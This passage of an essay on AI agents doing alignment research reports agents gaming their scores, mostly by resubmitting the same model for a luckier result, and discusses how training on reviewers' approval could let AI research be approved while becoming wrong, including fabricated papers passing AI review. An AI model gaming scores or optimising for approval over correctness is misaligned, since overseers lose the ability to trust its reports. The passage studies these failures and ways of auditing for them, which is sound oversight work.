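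The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later named. However, it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The AI was therefore better at criticising these papers than at writing them, which is encouraging for oversight. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

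Two papers are a small sample, and only the question about personas has much to do with alignment. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the project on tables and saw most of the same problems.

### Research judged by tests

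In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research that tests could score. Each team of five agents tried to reduce one of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and invented claims, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

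For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the share would be 0.6. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only some of the scores. Methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities didn't count.

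In all ten cases, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then chose one method for each failure and found that it worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an audit run by AI models, similar to the audit that produced the alignment scores Leike cites.

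For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The people had up to eight hours to write an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer of about 150. The researchers therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

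Software and AI judges checked the agents' work, but people had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and had built tests for it. Those choices mattered because the agents' methods didn't generalise when they worked on only one benchmark. In a separate run that required novel methods, the winning method for sycophancy scored at least as well as the usual one on the agents' benchmarks but did worse in the audit. The experiment therefore shows that agents can do the measurable part of alignment research once people have done much of the fuzzy part.

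A monitor found agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor may have missed other cheating, which this figure would not include.

Chen and colleagues also tested a step like the one Garriga-Alonso describes. They had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached 65% on the audit's measure of alignment. The released Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full training, so a slightly weaker model came close to that result with only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the same kind of audit was used both to guide the work and to measure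 the outcome. If the audit's AI judge misses a kind of bad behaviour, the high score doesn't show that the training removed it.

### Predictions that could turn out false

If evaluators' ability to check outputs explains when training works, failures should appear task by task as models improve. People should lose the ability to judge whether an experiment measures honesty long before they lose it for a program with thorough tests. Claude Opus 4.8's results fit this pattern, since it did well where tests could score the research and badly where they couldn't. This is weak support, because the open-ended projects were also longer and the human experts could still see what was wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a more abrupt change. Transformer quotes him as writing that problems are particularly likely when models go from less powerful than people to more powerful, because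 the range of things they could do then expands radically.

Researchers could test this explanation by having the same reviewers judge each new model on a fixed set of tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking tasks with known answers from research finished after a model's training data ends, and from problems that specialists can judge but other people can't. If models began to fail on every kind of task in the same generation, including those that software can check, the limits of human judgement would not explain it. A change in the models, such as a new tendency to deceive, would be a better explanation.

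The explanation also predicts that approval and quality will diverge on tasks that are hard to check. The table uses invented figures for three successive models. The same reviewers judge each model's research, and better-informed experts later find out which results were right.

| | Approved by reviewers | Later found right, if the prediction holds | Later found right, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
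| Model 1 | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 58% | 69% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 60% | 84% |

The approval figures are the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from them alone which was happening. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. Those papers were meant to fool the reviewers, however, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training widens the gap between approval and value.

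Delayed audits of AI research should find errors that immediate review missed, but they will usually do so for human research too, because later auditors have newer tools and more knowledge. A fair test therefore compares the share of known errors that immediate review found in each. Suppose immediate review finds 20 errors in a set of human papers, and an audit a year later finds 10 more. In a similar set of AI papers, immediate review finds 6 errors and the later audit finds 9 more. The AI papers have half as many known errors, but immediate review found only 40% of them, compared with two-thirds for the human papers. If the explanation is right, this difference will grow as models improve, provided developers train them on reviewers' approval. The explanation would be wrong if immediate review kept finding the same share of errors in AI papers as in human papers.

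Bodkin and colleagues describe other researchers' proposal that AI companies record how many defects they find in their research, how serious each one is and how long it took to discover. These records would provide some of the necessary data. Two separate reviews can give an earlier estimate of the number of errors. If each finds 20 errors and 10 are the same, each has found half of what the other found, which suggests about 40 errors in total. The true number is higher if the reviewers tend to miss the same things. In Litvak's test, all the AI systems missed the same seven omissions, so comparing their results could not have revealed them.

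Developers also need to be able to wait safely for the results of a delayed audit. They could start by auditing safety research on models they have already withdrawn, where finding a problem late does little harm, and use the results to decide how closely to check research on the next model.
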